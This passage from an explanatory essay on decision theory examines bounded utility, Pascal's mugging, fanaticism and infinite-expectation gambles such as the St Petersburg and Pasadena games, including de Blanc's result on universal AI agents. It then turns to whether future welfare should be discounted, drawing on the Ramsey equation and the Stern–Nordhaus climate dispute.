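A lower limit on utility leads to even worse choices about suffering. If x years of suffering have utility −(1 − exp(−x/100)), then 1,000 years for certain has utility −0.99995, and a 99.9 per cent chance of a billion years has utility −0.999. Someone with this function would choose the 99.9 per cent chance of a billion years over the certain 1,000.

A bounded function can even favour long shots. Barrett imagines an agent who is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ happy lives, but gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to being alone in it. She must choose between an act that adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is large and one that adds a single life if she is alone. Suppose that the utility of n lives is 1 − exp(−n/10⁸). The first act then adds less than 10⁻⁴³ to expected utility and the second adds about 10⁻²⁶, so she prefers a tiny chance of adding one life to a near-certainty of adding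 10⁶⁰. Beckstead and Thomas object more generally that timid theories let lives in distant galaxies, which nobody can affect, change what we should do here.

### A good life against one chance in a googol

In 1977, the economist Robert Aumann gave a well-known argument for bounding utility, which Tarsney (2023) quotes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Suppose Paul, the player in the St Petersburg gamble, has unbounded utility, and let x be a long, happy and useful life. Then there is some prize y such that Paul would trade x for a lottery that yields y with probability 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and death otherwise. If x has utility 1 and death has utility 0, any y with utility above 10¹⁰⁰ is enough, and such a prize must exist if utility is unbounded. Aumann found this about as hard to accept as infinite utility. But if utility cannot exceed 2, the lottery is never worth more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

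Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment due to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows how the same point could be used to exploit people. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for his victim's wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give the victim 10¹⁷ extra happy days. The victim thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that this is true. If he maximises his expected number of happy days, the promise is worth 100 days to him, and he hands over the wallet. If he is more sceptical, the mugger can name a larger number. The victim is safe only if the probability he gives each promise falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

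With the function 1 − exp(−x/100), he doesn't need to adjust his beliefs this way. No promise can be worth more to him than 100 years would be if every hour counted as much as his next one. If losing the wallet is as bad as losing one happy hour, he should refuse unless he puts the chance that the mugger is honest above about 1 in 877,000.

The moral version of the problem doesn't need a mugger. In Barrett's example, a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain through an anti-malaria charity or fund research into a mythical substance, with one chance in 10¹⁸ of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, so someone who maximises expected lives funds it and almost certainly achieves nothing. Barrett thinks this is clearly a mistake and looks worse the longer one reflects on it.

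Fanaticism also gives absolute priority to infinite goods. Given any finite good for certain and any probability p above zero, a fanatic prefers a p chance of some larger finite good. An infinite good is better than that larger good, so she must also prefer a p chance of the infinite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible, and can spend their resources on a magnificent finite utopia or on research into infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research, even as they became more and more certain it would fail. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that our intuitions may be unreliable for goods too large to imagine, and that in real cases we would suspect a trick or a hallucination.

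### Ignoring small probabilities

Barrett opposes fanaticism, but rather than bound utility he would leave value unlimited and ignore very small probabilities, an idea Nicolas Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Proposed thresholds range from 1 in 10,000 (the Comte de Buffon, 1777) to 1 in two quadrillion (the philosopher Bradley Monton, 2019). With Buffon's threshold, only the first 13 prizes of the St Petersburg gamble count. Each adds 1 to the expectation, so the gamble is worth 13.

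Beckstead and Thomas show that this simple form of the rule fails because the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers an even chance of ten happy years. If "ten happy years" is one outcome, its probability is 1/2 and the offer is excellent. But if we distinguish 10,000 equally likely ways those years could go, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. That is below Buffon's threshold, so we ignore them all and value the offer at nothing. If a prize can be any length of time between zero and one year, every exact length has probability zero, so we would ignore them all.

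A better rule, tail discounting, orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small probability's worth at each end, except to break ties. Describing outcomes more finely makes no difference, because near-identical outcomes stay next to each other in the order. But the rule still has a threshold, and it is extremely timid near that threshold. One life with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. The rule also permits some long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, any sure good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good.

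Barrett raises another problem. Suppose there is already a 1 per cent chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. That outcome is then no longer in the tail, so an extra 10⁻¹⁸ chance of it counts in full, and the donor should fund the research after all. Barrett therefore leans towards ignoring small probabilities of making a large difference. That rule gives the verdict he wants, but it sometimes fails to favour a prospect that is at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

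His answer to the devil is that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not, but it does not follow that nobody is bald. Similarly, no single trade seems to make the probability negligible, although by the end it clearly is. This is an attractive explanation of why each trade looks good and the whole series looks terrible. But it does not defend the bounded function in our example, because the trade its owner refuses lowers the probability from 0.997 to 0.996, and neither is close to negligible.

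Ignoring small probabilities can also lead to sure losses, as the philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued. To keep the numbers simple, Barrett illustrates this with a threshold of 5 per cent. There are two boxes:

| | Probability 0.9 | Probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $10 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $20 | Even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing |

Overall, the million has a probability of only 5 per cent. An agent who ignores it values Risky at $20 and Safe at $109, so she pays to have Safe. She then learns which column is true. If it is the left, Risky is worth $20 and Safe $10. If it is the right, the million now has a probability of 1/2, and Risky is worth $500,000. In both cases she pays again to swap Safe for Risky, which she could have had for nothing at the start.

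Barrett replies that fanatics do no better, because someone like Lin will pay any finite sum to swap a St Petersburg prize for a new ticket. But he acknowledges that bounded utility can avoid both kinds of loss, which is its main advantage over the other two approaches.

### Small changes in large probabilities

The examples so far mostly compare a sure thing with a tiny chance. Tarsney points out that real decisions rarely look like this. A voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and the vote raises it slightly. Humanity may well survive the coming century anyway, and a donation makes survival slightly more likely. Those who object to chasing tiny probabilities should presumably also object to giving up a lot for tiny changes in probability. They would then hold that there is some improvement, such as an extra year of happy life, and some probability so small that adding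 the improvement to every outcome is always better than shifting that much probability from one outcome to a better one, however much better it is.

This view leads to a cycle. Suppose a draw will select one of 1,000 tickets, each paying 1,001 years of happy life. An agent who holds this view prefers an extra year on every ticket to any gain that depends on a single ticket. We offer to add a year to every ticket if she gives up 1,001 years on ticket 1, and she accepts. We make the same offer with ticket 2, then ticket 3, and so on. After 1,000 trades, each ticket has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so she is certain to get 1,000 years instead of 1,001. She preferred each new arrangement to the one before, but she prefers the first to the last. If each ticket is less likely to be drawn, the cycle is longer, which Tarsney considers a mitigating circumstance but not a solution.

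Expected utility never produces cycles. So if every outcome could be better, a bounded function that always gives better outcomes higher utility cannot satisfy this view. Take a woman with a 99 per cent chance of living 1,000 years and a 1 per cent chance of dying today. She can add a year to both outcomes, or raise the chance of the 1,000 years to 99.02 per cent. The first option adds 1 to her expected years and the second adds only 0.2, so someone who maximises expected years would choose the first. But with the function 1 − exp(−x/100), the first adds 0.0001 to expected utility and the second adds 0.0002. The extra year adds so little because there is a 99 per cent chance that it comes on top of 1,000 others, where it makes almost no difference to utility. In this case the bounded function makes her more willing to give up a certain extra year for a small change in probability. Tarsney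 notes that the same can happen when we compare a slight reduction in the risk of human extinction with saving a life.

A utility function that reaches its limit comes closer to what opponents of fanaticism want. For example, it could give the same utility to every outcome at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives. But someone with this function would be indifferent between a trillion such lives for certain and two trillion for certain, which Tarsney finds implausible.

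Tarsney does not conclude that we should be fanatics. A similar argument for fanaticism needs the completeness axiom, which he is inclined to reject, and even then it yields only a weak version that is compatible with bounded utility. He recommends that people who dislike fanaticism allow their preferences to be incomplete. The agent with the 1,000 tickets could begin with no preference between most of the arrangements, and treat each choice as settling a preference from then on. She can then accept 999 trades but has to refuse the last, because it would leave her with an arrangement she already ranks below the first. Tarsney concedes that she may be unreasonably cautious, and that the only reason he has given to prefer his view to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive. Because her preferences are incomplete, no single utility function, bounded or unbounded, can represent them.

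## Can gambles with infinite or undefined expected utility be compared?

Someone who finds the drawbacks of bounded utility too serious can keep an unbounded function and accept that some gambles have infinite expected utility. She then needs a way to choose between such gambles other than comparing their expectations. In the St Petersburg gamble, each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The total is also infinite for a half chance of the gamble, where each prize adds ½, and for a version with doubled prizes, where each adds 2. If she goes by expectations, she must be indifferent between all three. Yet the doubled version pays more than the original however the coin lands, and she would surely prefer the original to a half chance of it.

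### The Pasadena game

Other gambles have no expected utility, not even an infinite one. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) discusses the Pasadena game, an example that the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004. A coin is again tossed until it lands heads, on toss n. If n is odd, the player gains 2ⁿ/n, and if n is even, she loses that amount.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
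|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Contribution to the expectation | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

Added in this order, the contributions approach ln 2, or about 0.69. But suppose we take two losses after every gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

If we subtract from each gain the loss that follows it, this becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, so the total is now about 0.35. We can also reach any other total, since the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 100, we add gains until the total passes 100, then a loss, then more gains until it passes 100 again, and so on. The contributions shrink towards zero, so the total settles at 100.

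A prospect is only a set of outcomes with their probabilities, so nothing in it makes the order of the tosses the right one. A single spin of a wheel with sectors of the right sizes would produce the same prospect without any tosses.

### Infinite expectations outside the casino

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that infinite expectations can also arise from ordinary uncertainty about how long the future will last. Suppose that civilisation has the same probability, h, of ending each year, and that we consider every value of h between 0 and 1 per cent equally likely. For a given h, civilisation can expect to last 1/h years. Values of h between 0.5 and 1 per cent add about 69 years to the overall expectation, values between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent add another 69, and each further halving adds 69 more. The overall expected duration is therefore infinite, even though it is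 finite for every value of h above zero.

The philosophers Martin Smith and Frank Hong try to exclude such cases by claiming that an agent always knows some limit on how well or badly an option could turn out, and that whatever she knows has probability 1. She would know, for example, that a fair coin won't land heads 100 times in a row. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. If infinitely many separate regions of the board each have a positive probability of being hit, large enough prizes for the less likely regions again give an infinite expectation. Otherwise, the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, and the agent should risk everything on a bet that wins her a chocolate bar if it does.

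*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2018) shows that one kind of idealised agent cannot avoid the problem. The agent acts, its environment returns a perception, and this continues for ever. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and a program can calculate a lower bound on each of these probabilities. For example, we could number all the programs and give program i a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Theorists call this kind of starting belief a universal prior.

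Suppose an agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions and is "computably unbounded". This means that a program can compute lower bounds on utility from the beginnings of some sequences, and that these bounds can be arbitrarily large. De Blanc proved that every policy, or rule for what to do after each possible history, then has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also computably unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

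The proof relies on the fact that short programs can print enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints a number N, there is an environment that first repeats everything the agent has seen so far and then, whatever the agent does, shows it perceptions worth at least N. The lower bound on this environment's probability shrinks at a computable rate, so infinitely often N is large enough to make up for the low probability. Infinitely many environments therefore add at least 1 each to the expected utility, as every toss does in the St Petersburg gamble. The victim of Pascal's mugging was safe only if his probabilities fell as fast as the mugger's promises grew, which is impossible with a universal prior.

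De Blanc lists four ways out:

- Utility could depend on something other than perceptions. Most people care about their families and not merely about their perceptions of them. The theorem does not cover such functions, although a similar result might.
- Utility could be uncomputable. If it equals the length of the shortest program that generates the perceptions, it is unbounded, but every policy has finite expected utility.
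- The agent could consider fewer environments.
- Utility could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest solution.

An agent that considers fewer environments by giving some of them zero probability will never come to believe in those environments, however much evidence it sees. But the theorem does not show that every agent with unbounded utility has infinite or undefined expected utilities, since an agent whose probabilities fall quickly enough can have only finite ones.

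### Comparing gambles state by state

We can compare two gambles even when their expected utilities are infinite or undefined. In 2008, the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory, which subtracts one gamble's payoff from the other's in each state of the world and takes the expectation of the difference. Suppose we add 1 to every St Petersburg prize and use the same coin tosses for both versions. Both expectations are infinite, but the difference in payoff is always 1, so the new version is better. Adding 1 to every payoff in the Pasadena game is an improvement for the same reason.

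Relative expectation theory leaves the ranking incomplete because it cannot compare two gambles when their difference has no expectation either. It cannot compare the Pasadena game with not playing, since the difference is the Pasadena game itself. It also cannot compare two St Petersburg tickets that depend on separate coins, because the expected gains and expected losses from swapping them are both infinite. The theory doesn't help de Blanc's agent choose between policies that start with different actions. Some environments reward one action with N and not the other, and their mirror images do the opposite, so the same argument gives infinitely many large differences on each side.

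One way to extend it is to assume that if two gambles are equally good, gaining one and giving up the other makes us neither better nor worse off. This is incompatible with another attractive idea, that gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good. Let Y be a St Petersburg gamble, and toss an extra coin before it starts. Gambles A and B depend on both the extra coin and Y:

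| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Twice what Y pays |
| B | Twice what Y pays | 2 |
| A and B together | 2 plus twice what Y pays | 2 plus twice what Y pays |

The gambles A, B and Y each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. If only the probabilities matter, all three are equally good, and exchanging two copies of Y for A and B should make no difference. But the exchange always leaves us exactly 2 better off. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2009 that we can't hold both that only the probabilities matter and that a sure gain is an improvement. They gave up the first view, which Goodsell thinks is probably giving up too much.

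### Keeping the finite axioms

Goodsell's own theory, in the chapter "Decision Theory Unbound", keeps completeness, transitivity and the sure-thing principle for finitely many cases. It also includes stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones is always an improvement. It has to give up only the countable sure-thing principle. Someone who accepts this theory will make the choices that cost Lin $50, but Goodsell proves that the remaining axioms are consistent with unbounded utility.

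The main idea of the proof is to cap the payoffs. For any number t, we reduce every payoff above t to t and raise every payoff below −t to −t. The capped gambles all have finite expectations. One gamble is better than another if its capped expectation is higher for every t beyond some point. Here are the capped expectations of some gambles whose ordinary expectations are all infinite:

| Gamble | Cap of 2¹⁰ | Cap of 2²⁰ |
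|---|---|---|
| Half chance of St Petersburg | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Half chance of doubled St Petersburg | 10 | 20 |
| St Petersburg | 11 | 21 |
| St Petersburg with 1 added to every prize | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| Doubled St Petersburg | 20 | 40 |

The order is the same at every higher cap, and it is mostly the order we would expect. Surprisingly, though, a half chance of the doubled gamble is worse than the original, whereas the two would be equally good if the gamble had a finite expectation. This doesn't depend on the caps, because a St Petersburg gamble pays 2 if the first toss lands heads and becomes a doubled St Petersburg gamble if it lands tails. It must therefore be better than an even chance of nothing or the doubled gamble.

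Caps do not settle every comparison. Consider a gamble that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. As the cap rises, the gamble's capped expectation keeps swinging between −1/3 and −2/3, so it is sometimes above and sometimes below a sure −1/2. Goodsell proves that some complete ranking agrees with the caps wherever they settle a comparison, but the proof does not show how to find the missing comparisons.

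Some of them follow if we add two symmetry principles. Shifting all utilities by the same amount, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, should not change which of two gambles is better, and reversing the sign of every payoff should reverse the ranking. Now suppose the alternating gamble is better than −1/2. If we multiply all its payoffs by −2, the new gamble must be worse than 1. But the alternating gamble is an even chance of −2 or the new gamble, so it is worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, and this contradicts the supposition. Supposing that it is worse than −1/2 leads to the opposite contradiction, so it must be worth exactly −1/2.

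Goodsell's axioms also leave open whether expected utility is the right guide when it is finite but there are infinitely many possible outcomes. A gamble that pays n if a coin first lands heads on toss n has an expected utility of 2. With any cap its expectation is less than 2, for example 1.998 with a cap of 10, so the ranking by caps puts it below a sure 2. Goodsell thinks we should be suspicious of ranking such gambles by expected utility, because the most natural argument for doing so relies on the countable sure-thing principle. This is a substantial loss, since these gambles had seemed unproblematic.

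A further continuity principle restores the usual rule. Suppose every gamble in a series is at least as good as some fixed gamble, and the expected difference between the series and a limiting gamble shrinks to zero. Under this principle, the limiting gamble must also be at least as good as the fixed one. Together with the symmetry principles, this also yields Colyvan's state-by-state comparisons and gives the Pasadena game a value of ln 2, the sum of its contributions when added in the order of the tosses.

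### Surreal utilities

Another approach is to replace the single symbol ∞ with many infinite numbers. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Each is built from two sets of earlier numbers, and lies above everything in the first set and below everything in the second. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. If only the second is empty, a first set containing just 0 gives 1, and a first set containing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end gives an infinite number, ω. The surreal numbers also include ω − 1 and the infinitesimal 1/ω, which is above zero but below every positive real number. The usual rules of arithmetic hold, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

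Suppose a fair coin toss yields ω on heads. If tails yields 0, 10,000 or −10,000, the gamble is worth ½ω, ½ω + 5,000 or ½ω − 5,000 respectively. With ∞ in place of ω, all three gambles would be tied. If tails yields −ω, the gamble is worth 0, or 0.8ω if the coin is instead biased to land heads nine times in ten. With ∞, both values would be undefined.

Chen and Rubio prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for these utilities. Infinite outcomes violate the ordinary continuity axiom, so their version of it allows infinitesimal probabilities. For example, a 1/ω chance of ω is worth 1. To show that such probabilities make sense, they describe a lottery with a $10 prize and infinitely many equally likely numbers, and someone who would accept a free ticket but would not pay any amount for one.

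The theory covers only finitely many states of the world, so it does not yet apply to the St Petersburg gamble or the Pasadena game. It deals with outcomes that are infinitely good in themselves, like the heaven in Pascal's wager. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) argues that such outcomes pose a different problem from unbounded finite utility. It also shows that giving up continuity is not enough to solve the St Petersburg problem, although Hájek and Nover had suggested it might be.

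### Hyperreal sums

Ord's method does apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. It uses the hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal members. An infinite sequence of real numbers represents each hyperreal. The sequence 1, 1, 1, … represents the ordinary number 1, and 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord also calls ω. We add and multiply sequences position by position, so 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …, and 1/ω is 1, 1/2, 1/3, ….

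Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that omits only finitely many positions is large. Exactly one of any set of positions and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the intersection of any two large sets. Mathematicians call a choice of large sets that follows these rules a free ultrafilter. There are many free ultrafilters, and nobody can specify one completely.

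Ord sums an infinite series by treating its sequence of running totals as a hyperreal number. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. For the St Petersburg gamble, however, the answer depends on how we arrange the sum. We can add the contribution of each toss, or we can go through the payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, adding each one multiplied by its probability, which is zero unless the payoff is one of the prizes.

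| Running total after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| By payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If we sum toss by toss, the gamble is worth ω. If we sum by payoff instead, the total after n steps is log₂ n rounded down, so the gamble is worth log₂ ω rounded down. This is still infinite, but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω.

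Ord sums by payoff, which ranks the original gamble above an even chance of the doubled one, as we have seen it must be. Summing by toss makes them equal, because the doubled gamble is worth 2ω and an even chance of it is worth ω, the same as the original. If we write L for log₂ ω rounded down, then by payoff the original is worth L, the doubled gamble is worth 2L − 2, and an even chance of it is worth L − 1. That is 1 less than the original, as in Goodsell's ranking.

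Summing by payoff has its own problem when we add 1 to every prize. Up to a payoff of 8, the original gamble has a total of 3. The improved version has prizes of 3, 5, 9 and so on, so its total is 3/2 + 5/4 = 2.75, because the prize of 9 comes one step later. At 9 its total rises to 3.875, while the original stays at 3. The original is ahead at every power of 2, and the improved version at all other steps from 3 onwards. If the ultrafilter counts the powers of 2 as a large set, the method ranks the improved version below the original, although it pays more however the coin lands. Goodsell's caps avoid this mistake because they reduce the largest prizes instead of leaving them out.

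Ord illustrates this kind of dependence on the ultrafilter with the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which equals (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions form a large set and −ω/2 if they do not. He accepts only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter and treats the others as indeterminate, which makes the ranking incomplete. Choosing a single ultrafilter would complete it, but the choice would be arbitrary.

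The method also violates the ordinary continuity axiom. Any positive real chance of an outcome worth ω is better than the St Petersburg gamble, so no such chance is exactly as good. Like Chen and Rubio, Ord would either drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities. He acknowledges having no principled reason to stop the sum at ω rather than at some other infinite number, such as ω/2. The method also cannot yet sum an infinite series of hyperreal numbers, which its own results can be. This matters for a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes that are themselves St Petersburg gambles.

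Ord argues that it is premature to bound utility merely to avoid infinite expectations, because such technical solutions exist. (He makes a similar argument about discounting endless streams of future welfare.) This is a fair reply to someone who objects only that infinite expectations are all equal, but it does not answer the argument from two tickets, which applies whatever infinite value we give the tickets.

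## Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

If the rate of pure time preference δ is a constant 1.5 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as 4.4 similar deaths a century from now. If δ is zero, a death today counts the same as a similar death a century from now.

Broome observed in 1994 that many philosophers find pure time preference reprehensible, while economists routinely discount the future. Part of this disagreement is a misunderstanding, because economists are usually discounting goods, while philosophers are usually thinking about welfare.

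### Discounting goods

There can be a reason to discount goods even if welfare counts the same at all times. If people become richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for us. The Ramsey equation, named after Frank Ramsey, combines this effect with pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which we should discount goods, or the money that buys them, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Eta (η) is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra unit falls by η per cent.

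To derive the equation, economists usually assume that consumption c gives a person welfare of c^(1−η)/(1 − η), or ln c if η = 1. An extra unit of consumption then adds c^(−η) to welfare. If η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η = 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra unit therefore falls by about ηg a year, and pure time preference lowers it by another δ. The choice of η also determines whether welfare has an upper limit. There is none if η = 1, but if η = 2, welfare is −1/c, which never rises above zero.

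The British government's treatment of health shows the difference between goods and welfare. Freeman and Groom explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) that the government discounts most public projects at 3.5 per cent a year, made up of 0.5 per cent for δ, 2 per cent for ηg and 1 per cent for catastrophic risk. For health it leaves out the 2 per cent, because a year of good health is not worth less to richer people. Freeman and Groom would rather convert health into money, raise its price by about 2 per cent a year, and discount it at the full rate, which gives almost the same result.

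If people are becoming poorer, r can be negative. With δ = 0.1 per cent, η = 2 and consumption falling by 1 per cent a year, r is −1.9 per cent, so an extra dollar counts for more the later it comes. The equation takes g as given, so it works only for projects too small to affect how rich people will be in the future. To judge a policy that could change the growth of the whole economy, we have to compare total welfare with and without it.

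### A million dollars of damage

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government that called for strong, immediate action. Another economist, William Nordhaus, favoured a more gradual start and objected that Stern's conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. The first and last rows of the table give their values, and the middle rows swap only δ between the two.

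| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

With Stern's values, it is worth spending up to $249,000 now to prevent the damage, about 53 times as much as with Nordhaus's. Pure time preference accounts for a factor of about four, and η and g account for the rest. Two people who reject pure time preference can therefore still disagree widely about how much to spend on the climate.

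Nordhaus chose his values so that r would match the return that investors actually earn. If capital earns 5.5 per cent, $4,700 invested today will grow to $1 million in a century, enough to pay for the damage. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen replied in 1992 that this kind of argument works only if somebody will really invest the money and hand it over, and only if money can make up for the harm. Even then, the argument gives a reason to discount money but doesn't show that the victims' suffering matters less.

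### The case for equal weight

In the nineteenth century the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives does not affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey agreed in 1928, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. Broome also argues that impartiality forbids giving someone's welfare less weight merely because of when they live. A toothache of a given intensity and length is just as bad for the person who has it in 2126 as in 2026, so if all that matters is how well people's lives go for them, the date is no reason to care less about it.

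Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child later steps on it, it seems to make no difference whether this happens tomorrow or in a hundred years, just as it makes no difference how far away a person is when a stray arrow hits them. Even a modest discount rate has an enormous effect over long periods. At 1.5 per cent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would count for more than ten trillion similar deaths today.

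Parfit and Cowen thought that people who discount welfare are usually concerned about something else that tends to change with time. Later effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, and we may owe more to our children than to strangers. But a prediction about nuclear waste in a thousand years may be more reliable than one about next year's share prices, and some later people may be poorer than us. We should therefore account for each of these considerations directly, rather than use the date as a rough substitute for all of them.

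### Extinction risk

Stern also thought that welfare should count equally whenever it comes. His 0.1 per cent is the yearly risk that humanity will be wiped out by something unrelated to the policy in question, such as a meteorite. If that risk is constant, the probability of surviving for t years falls exponentially. Multiplying future welfare by this probability has the same effect on the sum as discounting it, but the probability is part of the expectation E in the first section's formula, not the weight D(t).

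The distinction restricts the values we can choose. A preference can have any rate, but a probability has to fit the evidence. These are the chances of surviving a century at different rates:

| Yearly rate | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1.0% | 37% |
| 1.5% | 22% |

To justify Nordhaus's δ by extinction risk alone, one has to believe that humanity will probably not survive the next 50 years. Stern considered even a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century to be high. A similar difficulty arises with the 1 per cent that the British government adds to its discount rate for catastrophic risk. The official explanation combines the risks of extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, without saying how much is due to each. Freeman and Groom avoid the difficulty by proposing to keep the figure but justify it by the tendency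 of public projects to pay off most when society is already doing well.

Treating the risk as a preference also gives the wrong value to reducing it. Suppose that each year humanity survives has one unit of welfare and the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent. The expected total is then about 1,000 units, and halving the risk raises it to about 2,000. If we also discount welfare at 1.5 per cent, halving the risk raises the total only from 62.5 to 64.5. (If we don't know the yearly risk, our probability of survival falls at a rate that itself declines over time, so even this kind of discounting need not be exponential.)

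### How much must the present save?

If later welfare counts in full, there may be no limit to what we should give up for it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised this objection in the 1960s, and Kenneth Arrow took it up again in 1999. Suppose people alive today can give up one unit of consumption to provide 0.01 extra units every year for ever. With δ = 0, the total benefit eventually exceeds any fixed loss. Even if losing a unit hurts the present generation 50 times as much as gaining one helps a later generation, the benefits make up for the loss after 5,000 years. The same is true of the next unit, and of nearly everything else they have. With δ = 1.5 per cent, the endless stream is worth only 0.01/0.015, or about 0.67 units, so they may keep the first unit if everyone is equally well off.

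A small risk of extinction already sets a limit. At 0.1 per cent a year, the stream has an expected value of about 10 units, so the sacrifice is no longer worthwhile once a unit means more than ten times as much to those who give it up. It also matters whether later people are richer, which the example ignores. For a simple model that includes this, suppose that capital earns a return r, that all income comes from capital, and that society saves a share s of its income. Consumption then grows at g = s × r. On the best path, r must also equal δ + ηg, because otherwise moving some consumption from one year to another would increase the total. It follows that

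s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With a return of 4 per cent, the best shares to save are as follows:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 49% |
| δ = 1.5% | 62.5% | 31% |

Stern's δ and η would thus require people to live on one fortieth of their income. This alarming result does not show that δ is too low, because raising η to 2 reduces saving by more than raising δ to 1.5 per cent does. The model also leaves out technical progress, which makes later people richer whether or not anyone saves. Still, Ramsey remarked that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

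The philosopher Joseph Heath takes such results as evidence against a zero rate, since we test moral principles partly by whether we can accept what they imply. He thinks philosophers have adopted a zero rate almost unanimously, relying on arguments that are weaker than they suppose and ignoring its absurd or very radical consequences. Parfit and Cowen would reply that if no generation has to make very great sacrifices for others, we can limit what each generation owes directly. Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit because it also gives less weight to disasters that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice. But Heath's objection still applies to anyone who thinks we must maximize total welfare, because that view leaves no room for the limit.

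### People nearer to us in time

Arrow's own answer was that morality allows people to care more about themselves and those close to them. Stern wrote in 2008 that this was the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction". The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whose paper *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* takes its title from that remark, calls the idea discounting for kinship. A parent may do more for her own child than for a stranger, and perhaps a generation may likewise do more for the next generation than for its remote descendants.

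Parfit had raised two objections. The first is that we may give our own children more help than we give others, but this does not entitle us to seriously harm strangers, and much of the dispute about climate change concerns harm. The second is that the weight we give to people should stop falling at some point, because we owe something even to complete strangers. Under exponential discounting, it never stops falling. At 1.5 per cent a year, welfare 500 years from now counts 4.4 times as much as welfare 600 years from now, although we have no closer ties to the first group than to the second.

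Actual family ties would not produce a discount for society as a whole either. Suppose everyone has two children and concern halves with each generation. Each grandparent gives a grandchild a weight of 1/4, but every grandchild has four grandparents, so the weights add up to 1. They also add up to 1 for a great-grandchild, who gets a weight of 1/8 from each of eight great-grandparents. A weight that falls with each generation therefore has to come from a relationship between whole generations.

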